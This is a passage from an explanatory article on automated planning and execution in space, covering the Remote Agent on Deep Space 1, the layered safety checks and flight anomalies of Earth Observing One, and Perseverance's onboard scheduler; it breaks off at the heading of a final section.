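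With planners that guarantee the lowest cost, repair solved more problems than replanning in five of seven domains. Repair did better overall after one or two random actions, but replanning did better after five. With LAMA, a faster planner without that guarantee, repair solved more problems in three domains, fewer in three and the same number in one. Repaired plans were usually much closer to the old plans than replanned ones were, often by a factor of ten or more. These results support the earlier finding about stability but qualify the one about speed, since repair is faster mainly when little has changed. Both approaches have been used in space. The planner CASPER repaired the plans of the satellite Earth Observing One, and the Perseverance rover reschedules its activities on Mars.

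Neither repair nor replanning can help the car with the flat tyre, because no sequence of actions leads from its current state to the goal.

### When correction is enough

Replanning can replace foresight if the goal remains reachable at an acceptable cost after any mistake. In a second version of the 2004 Tireworld problem, a stranded driver can always call for roadside assistance, so there are no dead ends, and FF-Replan reached the destination in all 30 runs. But a call costs 100, as much as the reward for arriving. The shortest route has nine moves, which cost 1 each, and an average of 1.2 flats that need repair, since a flat on arrival doesn't matter. Its expected result is therefore 100 − 9 − 120 = −29. A driver who collected spare tyres on the way and gave up when stranded without one could expect almost 45.

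The absence of dead ends also doesn't rule out irreversible damage, because a dead end is only a state from which the stated goal can't be reached. A robot that breaks a vase on the way can still deliver its box, so breaking the vase doesn't lead to a dead end.

The competition also guaranteed two conditions that replanning assumes: the server always reported the exact state, and the simulated world did not change while the planner worked. Neither condition is certain on a real robot, so an error that would have been harmless in the competition can become irreversible.

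Foresight doesn't remove every risk either. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, point out that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited. In the Exploding Blocksworld problem of 2004, even the best policy fails about half the time. Planning ahead still helps there because it can find, before any block explodes, the policy most likely to succeed.

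Someone also has to check that mistakes are recoverable, which requires predicting their consequences. A designer, rather than the planner, can do this once for a whole domain, or can make mistakes recoverable by changing the environment, for instance by putting a spare tyre at every stop. A replanner is then safe to use on that road, but it cannot detect the danger on a road without those spares.

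## The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

FF-Replan relied on a simulated world that did not change while the planner worked. A spacecraft cruising between planets is one of the few real settings that come close to this, because it can usually wait for hours in a safe configuration. In May 1999, NASA let a planner control Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Engineers on the ground normally write a spacecraft's commands in advance, with a time for each. The Remote Agent, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), instead received goals and worked out the commands on board.

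### Four components

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how four components shared the work.

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | long-term goals, expected state of the probe | a planning problem for the next period |
| Planner | that problem, a model of the probe's activities | a timed plan |
| Executive | the plan, Livingstone's reports | commands to the flight software |
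| Livingstone | commands, sensor readings, a model of the hardware | the likely condition of each part, and recovery actions |

The experiment had only two long-term goals, which were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner had to add the activities needed to achieve them. To work out its position, for example, the probe had to turn its camera toward asteroids and photograph them. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives some of the rules in the planner's model. The engine must be on standby immediately before and after thrusting, the probe must point in one direction throughout, and thrusting takes 2,416 watts. A plan had 15 to 25 activities, some in parallel, and took 50 to 90 minutes to generate on the probe's 20-megahertz processor.

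When an activity was due to start, the executive broke it down into commands. To photograph an asteroid, the executive had to command a series of exposures and make sure the camera stayed on between them.

The planner, the executive and Livingstone each had its own model of the spacecraft, and a different team wrote each model, so anyone who wanted to know how the Remote Agent operated the camera had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues later suggested giving each part of the spacecraft to one team, which would write all three models of it.

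### How Livingstone inferred what had failed

PLANEX and SIPE accepted whatever description of the world they received, so a wrong sensor reading could mislead them. Livingstone treated sensors as parts that could fail like any other. Its model listed a few modes for each part, such as "on", "off" and "stuck on" for a switch, and described roughly what the sensors should read in each mode. A diagnosis assigned one mode to each part so that the modes together were consistent with the commands and the readings. Researchers call this method model-based diagnosis.

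Suppose the executive commands the camera switch to turn off, but a sensor still measures a current of 0.3 amps. Livingstone's model needs only the fact that the current is not zero.

| Switch | Current sensor | Consistent with the reading? |
|---|---|---|
| off | working | no |
| still on | working | yes |
| off | faulty | yes |
| still on | faulty | yes, but requires two failures |

Livingstone searched for the most likely consistent combination. With only this one reading, the answer depends on whether switches or sensors fail more often. The switches on Deep Space 1 also had position sensors. If the position sensor also reads "on", the switch could be off only if both sensors had failed at once, so it is more likely that the switch is still on.

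Most parts also had an "unknown" mode that was consistent with any reading. This let Livingstone detect unforeseen failures, as long as they affected a part in the model.

A diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose a remedy. In one test, the drift in the probe's orientation showed that one of two thruster valves was stuck closed, but not which one. Livingstone recommended a control mode that worked in either case.

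Livingstone found such remedies with the same model, by searching for the lowest-cost reachable state that met the executive's current requirements. These requirements mattered because a repair could disturb something else. For example, the mechanisms that steered the engine and the solar panels shared an electronics board. Switching the board off and on could restore contact with the engine's mechanism, but it would also interrupt control of the panels. Livingstone could therefore choose a safe repair only if the executive reported what the rest of the plan was using at that moment.

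### A camera that would not switch off

The team couldn't count on anything breaking during the experiment, so it simulated failures by feeding the Remote Agent false readings. In the first simulated failure, the camera switch appeared to be stuck on:

1. After a session of taking pictures, the executive commanded the camera to switch off, as planned.
2. The readings showed that the camera was still on, so the executive and Livingstone made repeated attempts to correct the problem.
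3. When these failed, Livingstone reported that the switch was permanently stuck.
4. The executive abandoned the plan, put the probe on standby and requested a new plan.
5. The planner received the remaining goals and the current state, including the stuck switch. It made a plan that left the camera on and allowed for the power it used.

Unlike PLANEX, which could repeat a failing action forever, the Remote Agent stopped trying to operate the switch and made a new plan that did not depend on it. Replanning could be slow because the probe could wait in its standby state. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) reports that the probe could remain in that state indefinitely without harm, and that the executive typically allowed one to four hours for a new plan.

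The simulated failure also helped the team keep the camera on. Two months before the flight, the managers of Deep Space 1 asked the team not to switch it off, because they worried about the effect on temperatures. They also limited the engine to about 12 hours of thrust. In response, the team replaced the six-day main test with a two-day version and kept the simulated failure active throughout, so that the Remote Agent could try to switch off the camera but never succeed.

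### The deadlock of 18 May

The two-day run began late on the morning of Monday, 17 May. At about seven the next morning, the engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not ended the engine's thrust as planned. The probe did not appear to be in danger. The Remote Agent was still running but had stopped carrying out the plan. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon. JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits the Remote Agent with listing possible reasons for the fault, but the technical reports describe engineers narrowing down the cause from the data the probe sent back.

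The fault involved two threads of the executive, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. Each thread waited for a signal from the other, did some work and signalled back. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, print the relevant code. In simplified form, the first thread ran this loop:

```
repeat forever:
    if seen == event1.count:        # no new signal since last time
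        sleep until event1 is signalled
    seen = event1.count
    signal event2                   # lets the other thread continue
```

Each signal adds one to the event's counter. The comparison is there to stop the thread from going to sleep if a signal has arrived while it was busy. It doesn't help if the signal arrives between the comparison and the sleep:

1. The first thread compares the two numbers, finds them equal and is about to go to sleep.
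2. The processor switches to the second thread, which signals event 1. The counter goes up, but the first thread isn't asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
3. The second thread goes to sleep until somebody signals event 2.
4. The first thread continues from where it stopped and goes to sleep without comparing the numbers again.

Each thread is now waiting for a signal that only the other can send, which is called a deadlock. The remedy is to put the comparison and the sleep in a critical section, code that the other thread cannot interrupt. The signal then comes either before the comparison, which detects it, or after the first thread is asleep, when it wakes the thread.

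The plan was correct, so a validator would have simulated the end of thrusting and found no error. Validation assumes that some program will carry out each action. Livingstone probably did not help either, because its model covered the engine, switches and valves but not the executive's threads, and an engine that keeps thrusting until it receives a command to stop is working normally. People on the ground noticed the discrepancy between the plan and the commands.

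### Testing and model checking

The fault had not appeared in over 300 hours of system tests, and JPL counts about 3,000 runs on the ground without it. Such tests are weak evidence that threads will interact correctly, because the tester controls the inputs but not when the processor switches between threads. The same test can therefore pass many times and then fail.

The number of possible orders grows quickly. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but they can be in only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, so many orders pass through the same combination. A model checker therefore records the states it has explored and explores none of them twice. It starts from the initial state and computes every state that could come next, whichever thread moves. It stops when it has no new states left or finds one that breaks a requirement, in which case it prints the steps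 that led there. This is much like a planner's forward search, with an error in place of the goal.

The number of states can still become too large, because every variable multiplies it. Somebody therefore has to write a simplified model of the program first, which is most of the work. In April and May 1997, researchers at Ames used the model checker SPIN on part of the executive. They took about 12 person-weeks to condense about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. Checking the model took about one more week, and a typical run of SPIN lasted no more than 20 seconds. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, gives a lower figure for the modelling, about one and a half work-months.

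SPIN found five errors, four of them serious, and the executive's programmers thought that testing would probably have missed them. One error, which had the same form as the later deadlock, was in an execution monitor. This small program woke up whenever the recorded state of the probe changed and checked the conditions that running tasks depended on, such as the camera being on. If a change arrived after the program had checked for new ones but before it went back to sleep, it could miss the change and fail to detect a discrepancy.

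The researchers recommended a critical section in 1997, but the software flown in 1999 contained the same mistake. Havelund and colleagues explain that the programmers wrote the faulty part of the executive after the study ended. The study was meant to evaluate SPIN, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight, and the group lacked the resources to check the whole program.

After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames researchers the executive's code without revealing where the error was. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, puts the code at 10,000 lines. Starting on a Friday afternoon, some of the researchers read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modeled these lines in Java, and a tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN. By Sunday they had found the deadlock.

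The researchers already knew that the error concerned communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. SPIN then confirmed their suspicion. The model took only two or three hours to write because it covered so little of the program. Their success therefore doesn't show that a model checker alone would have found the error in a weekend.

Simplifying a program can also introduce mistakes. The event counter can grow without limit, which would give SPIN infinitely many states, so the Java model counted only up to 2 and then returned to 0. Three signals in a row therefore left the counter at the same value as no signals. The group later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as whether two counters were equal, and used an automatic proof program to keep the simplified version faithful to the original. Lowry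 reports that, with such tools, the amount of code one person could analyse in a day rose from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002.

### Testing the planner

The planner could fail by producing a wrong plan or by producing none in time. To detect wrong plans, Smith and colleagues wrote a program that compared finished plans with requirements expressed in logic. Spacecraft engineers had reviewed the English version of these requirements. The test went further than VAL's, which checks plans against the planner's own action model. If the planner's model contradicted a requirement, a plan could obey the model and still fail the test.

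The test cases varied 20 parameters, such as the starting time and the length of turns. Trying every combination was impossible, so the team generated cases in which every pair of values occurred together at least once. They added others that changed only one value from the expected scenario. Running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks, largely because people had to interpret the results.

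Pairwise testing can miss a failure that depends on three values. One such failure depended on the time needed to start the engine, the time left before the next imaging session, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. A plan may be hard to find only when the start-up is slow, the session is soon and the turn is long. The tests might cover every pair of these conditions without ever combining all three.

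The team had also assumed that turns lasted at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour. Shortening the scenario from six days to two removed the spare time between activities and forced the planner to undo and retry more of its choices. In the last months before the flight, people working outside the formal tests found a series of new problems. In most of them, the planner was working correctly but couldn't finish its search in time.

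It was too late to repeat the whole test programme, so the team concentrated on the times at which the probe might need a new plan. A failure could come in any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. The team identified 25 boundary times at which the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 cases at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, or about 14 minutes in two days. The team accepted that risk and prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if the planner failed.

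The planner worked without faults in flight, though its first search went differently than in a rehearsal the day before. The engineers later found that the file listing the asteroids to photograph differed between the probe and the ground. Nayak and colleagues regard this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes to its goals. But it also means that the rehearsal tested a slightly different problem. If the engineers had approved the rehearsed plan and assumed that the probe would produce the same one, their approval would not have applied to the plan used in flight.

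The number of bugs the tests found in the Remote Agent as a whole is uncertain. Nayak and colleagues report over 800 in six months, while Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 in 18 months. Bernard and colleagues attribute fewer than 10% of the planner's problem reports to its general search program. The team had concentrated on testing the models of the spacecraft and had tested the general programs only in passing. The deadlock was in one of those general programs. Bernard and colleagues concluded that such programs deserve formal checking, which is expensive, but every mission that reuses the programs shares the cost.

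### The second run

The first run had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives. For the rest, the team wrote a new six-hour scenario and tested it overnight, together with a patch for the deadlock. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the scenario but decided not to send the patch. The deadlock was unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team had a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if it did. The patch would have changed a program that had been through months of tests, and there was no time to repeat them. Since the first deadlock had done no harm, leaving the fault in place was reasonable.

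On Friday, 21 May, the Remote Agent correctly handled three more simulated failures, in an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster. A real failure also occurred during engine start-up, when a message confirming the engine's new state never reached the Remote Agent. The Remote Agent therefore stopped the start-up sequence, and from then on its record of the engine's state was wrong. Luckily, this caused no further trouble, and the rest of the scenario went ahead. Resending the sensor values at regular intervals would have prevented the problem. The team had known that lost messages could mislead the Remote Agent, but had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

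The probe's main protection lay outside the Remote Agent. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's fault-protection software, could disable the Remote Agent completely. A separate program then cut off its communication with the rest of the flight software, so the shutdown didn't depend on the executive's threads. The Remote Agent could therefore do harm in only two ways before it was disabled, by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending a bad command.

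Before the flight, engineers on the ground reviewed records of test runs to guard against bad commands. A group at JPL also used a database to check about 60 of these records automatically against the probe's operating rules, and all of them passed. On the probe, each new plan went from the planner to the executive without a separate validator or a person checking it, whereas Earth Observing One later had several layers of checks on its commands.

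By the end of the second run, the Remote Agent had met 100% of its objectives. These were capabilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure, so meeting them all is weak evidence of how often it would have succeeded on a long mission. It handled all four simulated failures, which involved hardware that its models described. The two real faults were both missed signals, one between two threads and the other between the flight software and the Remote Agent. Such signals were necessary because the work was divided among several programs, but neither the planner's model nor Livingstone's included the possibility of losing one.

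## Earth Observing One and repeated safety checks

NASA launched the satellite Earth Observing One in November 2000 to test cameras. In 2003, JPL and its partners began uploading software called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which had become the satellite's main operations system by November 2004. Unlike the Remote Agent, this software checked the planner's decisions at several levels.

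*Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) describes an example from 7 May 2004. The satellite photographed Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano, at 13:40, and an onboard program detected increased heat in the image. By 15:03, the planner had dropped an observation of another volcano, Stromboli, to make room for a second picture of Erebus, which the satellite took at 20:10. With planning on the ground, the same response would have taken 12 to 26 days.

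### From schedule to command

The planner, CASPER, worked by plan repair. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, explain that it searched the schedule for conflicts, or violated constraints, and resolved them one at a time until none remained. If two observations together needed more power than the satellite had, for example, CASPER could delete one of them. A fully detailed schedule for one week would have needed about 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had only 32, so it planned the week in outline and filled in the details about six hours ahead.

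The executive, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), turned each scheduled activity into commands and checked the constraints again before sending them. All its commands passed through a small program called the flight software bridge. Operators could use the bridge to cut off the autonomy software or shut it down, but the bridge did not check the commands. The satellite's original flight software made the last check. It could reject a dangerous command from any source, including people on the ground, and could put the satellite into a safe state. CASPER needed tens of minutes to respond to a change, SCL a few seconds and the flight software less than one second.

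### An instrument left on too long

Hyperion, a camera that records 220 bands of the spectrum, could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. The limit for the other main camera, the Advanced Land Imager, was 60 minutes. *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, lists the safeguards against overheating.

| Level | Safeguard | What it could take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Check that a turn-off command follows each turn-on command within the limit | The command sequence |
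| CASPER | Plan both commands together, within the limit | Predicted states, in detail for about six hours |
| SCL | Time the instrument and turn it off if it has been on too long | The present state and the time elapsed |
| Flight software | Turn the instrument off if it has been on too long or Hyperion is too hot | The present state and the time elapsed |

These safeguards cover different failures. If an error in CASPER left Hyperion on for 25 minutes, SCL would turn it off at the time limit. If the autonomy software crashed while Hyperion was on, the flight software would still turn it off. But SCL and the flight software act only when the time has run out, which may ruin the observation. CASPER could avoid this by planning a shorter observation.

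SCL had a detailed model of the satellite's present state but generally did not model future states. For example, the satellite's recorder could hold 63 files, and SCL checked that a new recording would not exceed this limit. If the recorder had room for only one more file and an important observation was due in two hours, SCL would still allow a minor observation to use that space, because this would not exceed the limit. CASPER could detect the conflict because it predicted how many files would be in use later. SCL could therefore repeat CASPER's checks on single actions, but not its check of the whole schedule.

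### Three checks around each command

SCL compared the satellite's state with its model at three points:

1. Before sending a command, it tested the command's preconditions.
2. After sending it, it checked that the satellite had received it.
3. When the effect was due, it checked that the state had changed as expected.

If a precondition was false, SCL could wait for a while. If an important command failed, SCL usually tried again. If the command still had no effect, the expected change never appeared in SCL's database. CASPER compared this database with its predictions, corrected the predictions, and repaired any conflicts that the correction caused.

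The cameras often recorded for a few seconds longer than planned and used more memory. CASPER would then reduce its forecast of free memory and could drop a later observation that would no longer fit in memory.

A discrepancy could also prompt unnecessary changes to the plan. If a device was due to be on at 10:00, SCL had to send the command slightly early. The device might then start drawing power before 10:00, while CASPER still projected an additional draw from 10:00 onwards. CASPER would count the same power twice and might delete observations to prevent a shortage that would never occur.

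According to NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, sensor data reached SCL at varying rates, so the team left out several checks for commands that could not wait. SCL sent these commands much as the satellite would have run an ordinary sequence written on the ground.

### How the team found the hazards

The engineers started from reports of past observations, the satellite's operations manual and spreadsheets of timing rules. They also read the documents describing the flight software's fault monitors, because normal operations should not trigger them. Then they gave CASPER old observation requests and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a constraint. They also compared the simulated results with telemetry, the measurements the satellite had sent back at the time. This method works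 well for familiar operations but can't reveal a missing constraint that no past observation depended on.

Experts on each part of the satellite, such as its power supply, recorder and navigation, studied the commands the new software could issue and listed how these could cause damage. For each hazard, they considered safeguards in the operating procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. The team built every safeguard that took only reasonable effort.

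As with the Remote Agent, there were too many combinations to test. Even two values for each of 38 parameters would give 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues) reports that the team instead varied a typical scenario and simulated over six years of operations in six months. The main simulator tested activities against the constraints in CASPER's model, so it could not detect errors in those constraints. The team therefore also wrote a safety monitor without using either CASPER's or SCL's model. It checked the actual commands for violations, but its rules came from the same safety reviews, so it would also miss any hazard the experts had overlooked.

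### What went wrong in flight

By July 2005 the satellite had taken over 3,000 images under the software's control. NASA JPL counted about 25 anomalies, four of which caused images to be lost. Errors in the models were the most common cause.

The clearest case of a lower level correcting the planner occurred on 19 June 2005. While trying to separate two overlapping observations, CASPER scheduled a command to open the camera covers without one to close them. The open covers conflicted with later observations, so CASPER deleted those observations but kept a command to turn the satellite back towards the Earth. Turning with the covers open could have exposed the cameras to the sun. SCL detected the open covers and closed them before turning the satellite. The engineers later patched CASPER's scheduling algorithm.

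They had already patched it after a similar problem on 21 February. That time, overlapping observations led CASPER to put the satellite into a state that conflicted with every later observation. CASPER kept deleting them, and 11 were lost. SCL didn't catch the problem because an empty schedule doesn't violate any safety constraint. Operators noticed it when no images arrived.

On 1 April 2004, a timing bug in the flight software made SCL record that a data-processing step had failed, although it had succeeded. Two image analyses depended on that step. CASPER had already sent the first to SCL, which blocked it. The second was due an hour later, so CASPER had time to remove it from the schedule. Operators saw the warnings afterwards. Both programs had responded correctly to a false report. Tran and colleagues suggest checking more than one record of whether a step has finished.

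Three other anomalies came from checks that were wrong or received incorrect or outdated information:

- **14 July 2004:** SCL refused to turn on the radio transceiver until its voltage and current were correct, but those readings are valid only once it is on. SCL therefore blocked the transmission of images, and also blocked the command to erase them afterwards. Operators transmitted the images by hand, and the engineers removed the constraint.
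- **11 August 2004:** The command to stop the recorder went out a couple of seconds before the cameras had stopped. SCL had a rule against this, but its database was out of date and the check passed. People found the error by examining the commands, and the engineers changed CASPER's model to stop the recorder later.
- **26 February 2005:** A camera cover closed correctly, but the processor was too busy for SCL to register the change in time. SCL sent the command again, which did no harm. Tran and colleagues suggest using a second sensor reading to confirm the cover's position.

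On 31 January 2005, an operator turned on the transceiver for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to be turned on only when it was off, and off only when it was on. CASPER therefore deleted the next scheduled contact, which included a command to turn on the transceiver. When the operator turned the transceiver off again, CASPER did not restore the contact because adding it so late was risky. The engineers removed the constraint after deciding that doing so would not endanger the satellite.

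The most puzzling case came on 19 November 2003, when the recorder lost power. In *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, Chien, Sherwood and colleagues trace the loss to a routine memory-checking task that got no processor time for more than eight seconds. The delay triggered a fault response that was missing from the available documents, and the engineers found it only by reading the code. The task was not urgent, so they changed the response to an error message.

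The remaining cases mostly concerned the connections between programs, or between the ground and the satellite.

| Date | Cause | What detected it | Response and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2003 | A command to the Advanced Land Imager had incorrect fields | The imager rejected it | Engineers corrected the software and the simulator, which had not checked one of the fields |
| 7 April 2004 | The new software's many commands overflowed a buffer | The processor reset | The autonomy software was down for several days; engineers concluded that tests should imitate real operations more closely |
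| 15 November 2004 | Two upload procedures used different memory addresses, so CASPER read random data as goals | CASPER | CASPER reloaded its current plan; staff combined the procedures |
| 1 December 2004 | CASPER ignored a supporting activity that was due within 40 minutes | CASPER found a conflict | It deleted the observation; staff now reject goal files that are too late |
| 6 December 2004 | Staff gave two recordings the same file number | SCL and the recorder | The second recording failed; a ground program now checks for duplicates |
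| 7 February 2005 | An image-analysis program overwrote CASPER's data | The processor reset | Engineers corrected the memory address |
| 2 May 2005 | Ground software deleted a goal file while CASPER was reading it | Operators, after missed contacts | They made contact by hand and shut down the autonomy software; staff changed the procedure |

### Independent checks and shared errors

The usual argument for redundancy assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous command in 100. If the errors are independent, all three miss the same command only once in a million. Now suppose that one dangerous command in 1,000 involves a hazard missing from the list behind all three checks. The probability that all three miss a dangerous command is then

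0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001

or about 1,000 times as high. A fourth check based on the same list would hardly reduce it.

The checks on Earth Observing One were only partly independent. The flight software was older than the CASPER and SCL models and was written by different people, so it could catch errors in both. But the modellers had used the flight software's documents as a source. Those documents left out the eight-second limit, so comparing CASPER with SCL could not have revealed the omission.

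CASPER and SCL were more closely related, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. In one example, Cichy and colleagues write in both their text and the code comments that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration. But the model requires the cover to be "closed", and the generated check repeats this. This may be only a slip in the printed example, but it shows how a check generated from a faulty model would enforce the error instead of detecting it. Generated checks are still useful when the satellite's state changes after CASPER has planned, or when a programming error makes CASPER violate its own model.

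Each added check can also block a safe command. That risk was acceptable on Earth Observing One because the satellite was normally safe when it did nothing. Customers paid about $1,000 to $2,000 for an image, so the 11 observations lost in February 2005 were worth at most about $22,000, while the mission had cost over $100 million. Cichy and colleagues therefore considered a missed image tolerable and damage to the satellite unacceptable.

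The flight record supports the claim that a separate executive can catch a planner's mistakes, most clearly in the case of the open covers. It provides little evidence about the final safety check, which the flight software performs, because none of the anomalies described involved the flight software rejecting a dangerous command from SCL.

Giving a planner and an executive the same model can prevent disagreements between them, and researchers at NASA Ames did this in a system called IDEA. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that a single model would be easier to validate than the separate ones on Earth Observing One. But the executive would then share the planner's modelling errors, as a validator does when it uses the planner's action model.

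## The Perseverance rover and its two kinds of planner

Earth Observing One was normally safe when idle, so its operators could accept a missed picture. Idle time is a bigger problem for Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021. The rover uses more power awake than its generator supplies, so it naps during the day to save energy. Since October 2023, an onboard planner has scheduled the naps, the heating of the motors and the work in between. In December 2025, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, planned routes for two of the rover's drives. The rover follows each new schedule without human approval, but engineers checked and changed Claude's routes before sending them to Mars.

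### From fixed times to priorities

Earlier Mars rovers, and Perseverance in its first two years, followed lists of activities with fixed starting times. Operators could not predict exactly how long a rover would take to drive around rocks or warm up its arm, so they allowed plenty of time for each activity. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the rover Curiosity, whose activities finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake and idle until the next starting time. Shorter allowances would have caused cancellations, because an activity that ran late could use up the next one's time. Operators chose allowances that kept such failures below one plan in 100.

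The onboard planner instead receives a list of activities, each with a priority, an expected duration, a window of permitted times and other constraints. It builds a schedule in five steps:

1. Take the activity with the highest priority that it has not yet considered.
2. Find the times that satisfy the activity's constraints.
3. Add the heating that the activity needs.
4. Check that the rover can be awake at that time and that the battery will hold enough charge.
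5. If everything fits, place the activity. Otherwise, leave it out. Return to step 1.

The planner doesn't move or delete an activity it has already placed to make room for another. Suppose a photograph has a high priority and can start at any time from 10:00 to 12:00, while a weather measurement has a low priority and must start at 10:00. Each takes an hour, and they can't overlap. If the planner puts the photograph at 10:00, it leaves out the weather measurement, although starting the photograph at 11:00 would leave room for both. A planner that backtracked would fit both in. The operators can also do this by giving the weather measurement the higher priority.

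Steps 3 and 4 require predictions. A motor must reach a safe temperature before it moves, and warming it takes longer in the cold morning than in the afternoon. Two activities scheduled next to each other can share heating if they use the same part of the rover, so the energy an activity needs depends on what the planner has already placed beside it. The planner treats temperature as constant within each 10-minute interval to keep the calculation short. It predicts the battery's charge by adding up rates of consumption and supply, much as VAL does for a plan with continuous effects.

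### Small delays and new schedules

A second program, the plan controller, acts as executive and execution monitor. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* explains that the controller can start an activity early if the previous ones have finished and the rover has enough energy, or hold it back, for instance while a motor is still too cold. The controller makes these adjustments once a second without calling the planner. If an activity has waited too long, the controller vetoes it, and the planner looks for another time for it.

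The planner makes a new schedule only after certain events, an arrangement known as event-driven rescheduling. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, list the events:

- A new plan takes effect, or the rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or the controller vetoes or aborts it.
- An activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled.
- A timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

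If a drive ends 20 minutes early, for example, the planner may move the remaining work forward and let the rover sleep sooner. The planner also reschedules after a failed drive, but it doesn't diagnose the failure. It checks which remaining activities the operators still allow.

Calculating a new schedule takes time, so an activity due to start immediately might already be late when the schedule is ready. The planner therefore schedules no new activity to start within a short "commit window" after the calculation begins. During that window, the controller continues with activities from the old schedule and still checks whether each is ready to start.

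### Why the designers kept the algorithm simple

Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, and the planner shares it with programs that keep the rover safe. The designers aimed for each planning run to take less than 30 seconds, with an upper estimate of 60. They also limited how often the planner could run, so that replanning after a series of small unexpected events would not take processor time from the other programs.

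Leaving out backtracking made the run time much easier to bound. Ten activities can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a planner that backtracks may have to try many of them, while the onboard planner tries only one. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives a formula for the onboard planner's run time. Its fastest-growing term rises with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number of activities multiplies that term by eight. The planner also considers only part of the operators' list at a time, which keeps the number of activities small.

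To prove that the planner always terminates, the designers showed that the size of the input limits the work in every part of the algorithm. An earlier version used a root-finding method that might have needed an unknown number of steps, so they replaced it with a look-up in a table of heating times, which always takes the same time. The proof doesn't show that a schedule is safe or makes good use of the day.

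The team also favored simplicity because it made testing easier. Before choosing an algorithm, the team estimated how much testing each candidate would need. It considered adjusting the commit window to the expected length of each calculation, which would have wasted less time, but decided that the gain did not justify the extra complexity. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, lists several finished features that the team never switched on because testing them and preparing operators to use them would have taken more effort than they were worth. One would have let the planner choose a more demanding version of an activity when the rover had energy to spare.

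A predictable algorithm also helps engineers review the rover's scheduling afterwards. The rover can't send every step of every calculation to Earth, so it sends summaries. Engineers can then run the same scheduling code on Earth from the same starting conditions and see each step.

### Testing one rule at a time

Reich and Chien consider the scenario-based tests used for Earth Observing One insufficient for Perseverance because the rover is more complex and the Martian surface is less predictable than an orbit. The rover's team therefore focused on testing one capability at a time.

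Parjan and Gaines describe tests of the conditions that link activities. An operator can require that an earlier activity succeeded, that it finished whether or not it succeeded, or that it either finished or dropped out of the schedule. In one test, activity C required A to succeed, while D required C only to have finished or dropped out. When the engineers made A fail, the planner removed C from the schedule but still ran D. If D had required C to finish, D would have dropped out too. The rover's drivers use conditions like D's to stop one failure from cancelling the rest of the day's activities.

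Under another rule, the planner treats a condition as false if it refers to an activity missing from the current plan and the two before it, even if the condition requires that the activity is *not* scheduled. Under the closed-world assumption, that negative condition would be true. The rover's rule is more cautious, because an operator who types the wrong activity number will block an activity instead of releasing it by accident.

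The team used four test systems:

| Test system | Real parts | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Quick drafts of tests |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and computer | Run times and some heating tests |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Complete rehearsals |

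By early 2025, the team had completed 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. Several of the critical problems concerned heating, which continues while the rover sleeps. When the rover goes to sleep, control of the heating passes from one computer to another. The engineers either corrected the software and repeated the test or gave operators a new rule for avoiding the problem.

Most of this testing took place more than a year after the landing, so the team could adapt hundreds of real plans and use real temperatures and durations. It therefore dropped a planned series of tests with randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien say such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from the landing.

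Between May and July 2023, the team tested the planner on Mars in three stages. In the first, it controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved nothing. In the second, it also managed naps, heating and radio contacts. In the third, it ran a whole Martian day, or sol, of real work. The first version in regular use could change when activities happened but mostly kept their order. A later version could reorder them and add optional ones.

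### The record since 2023

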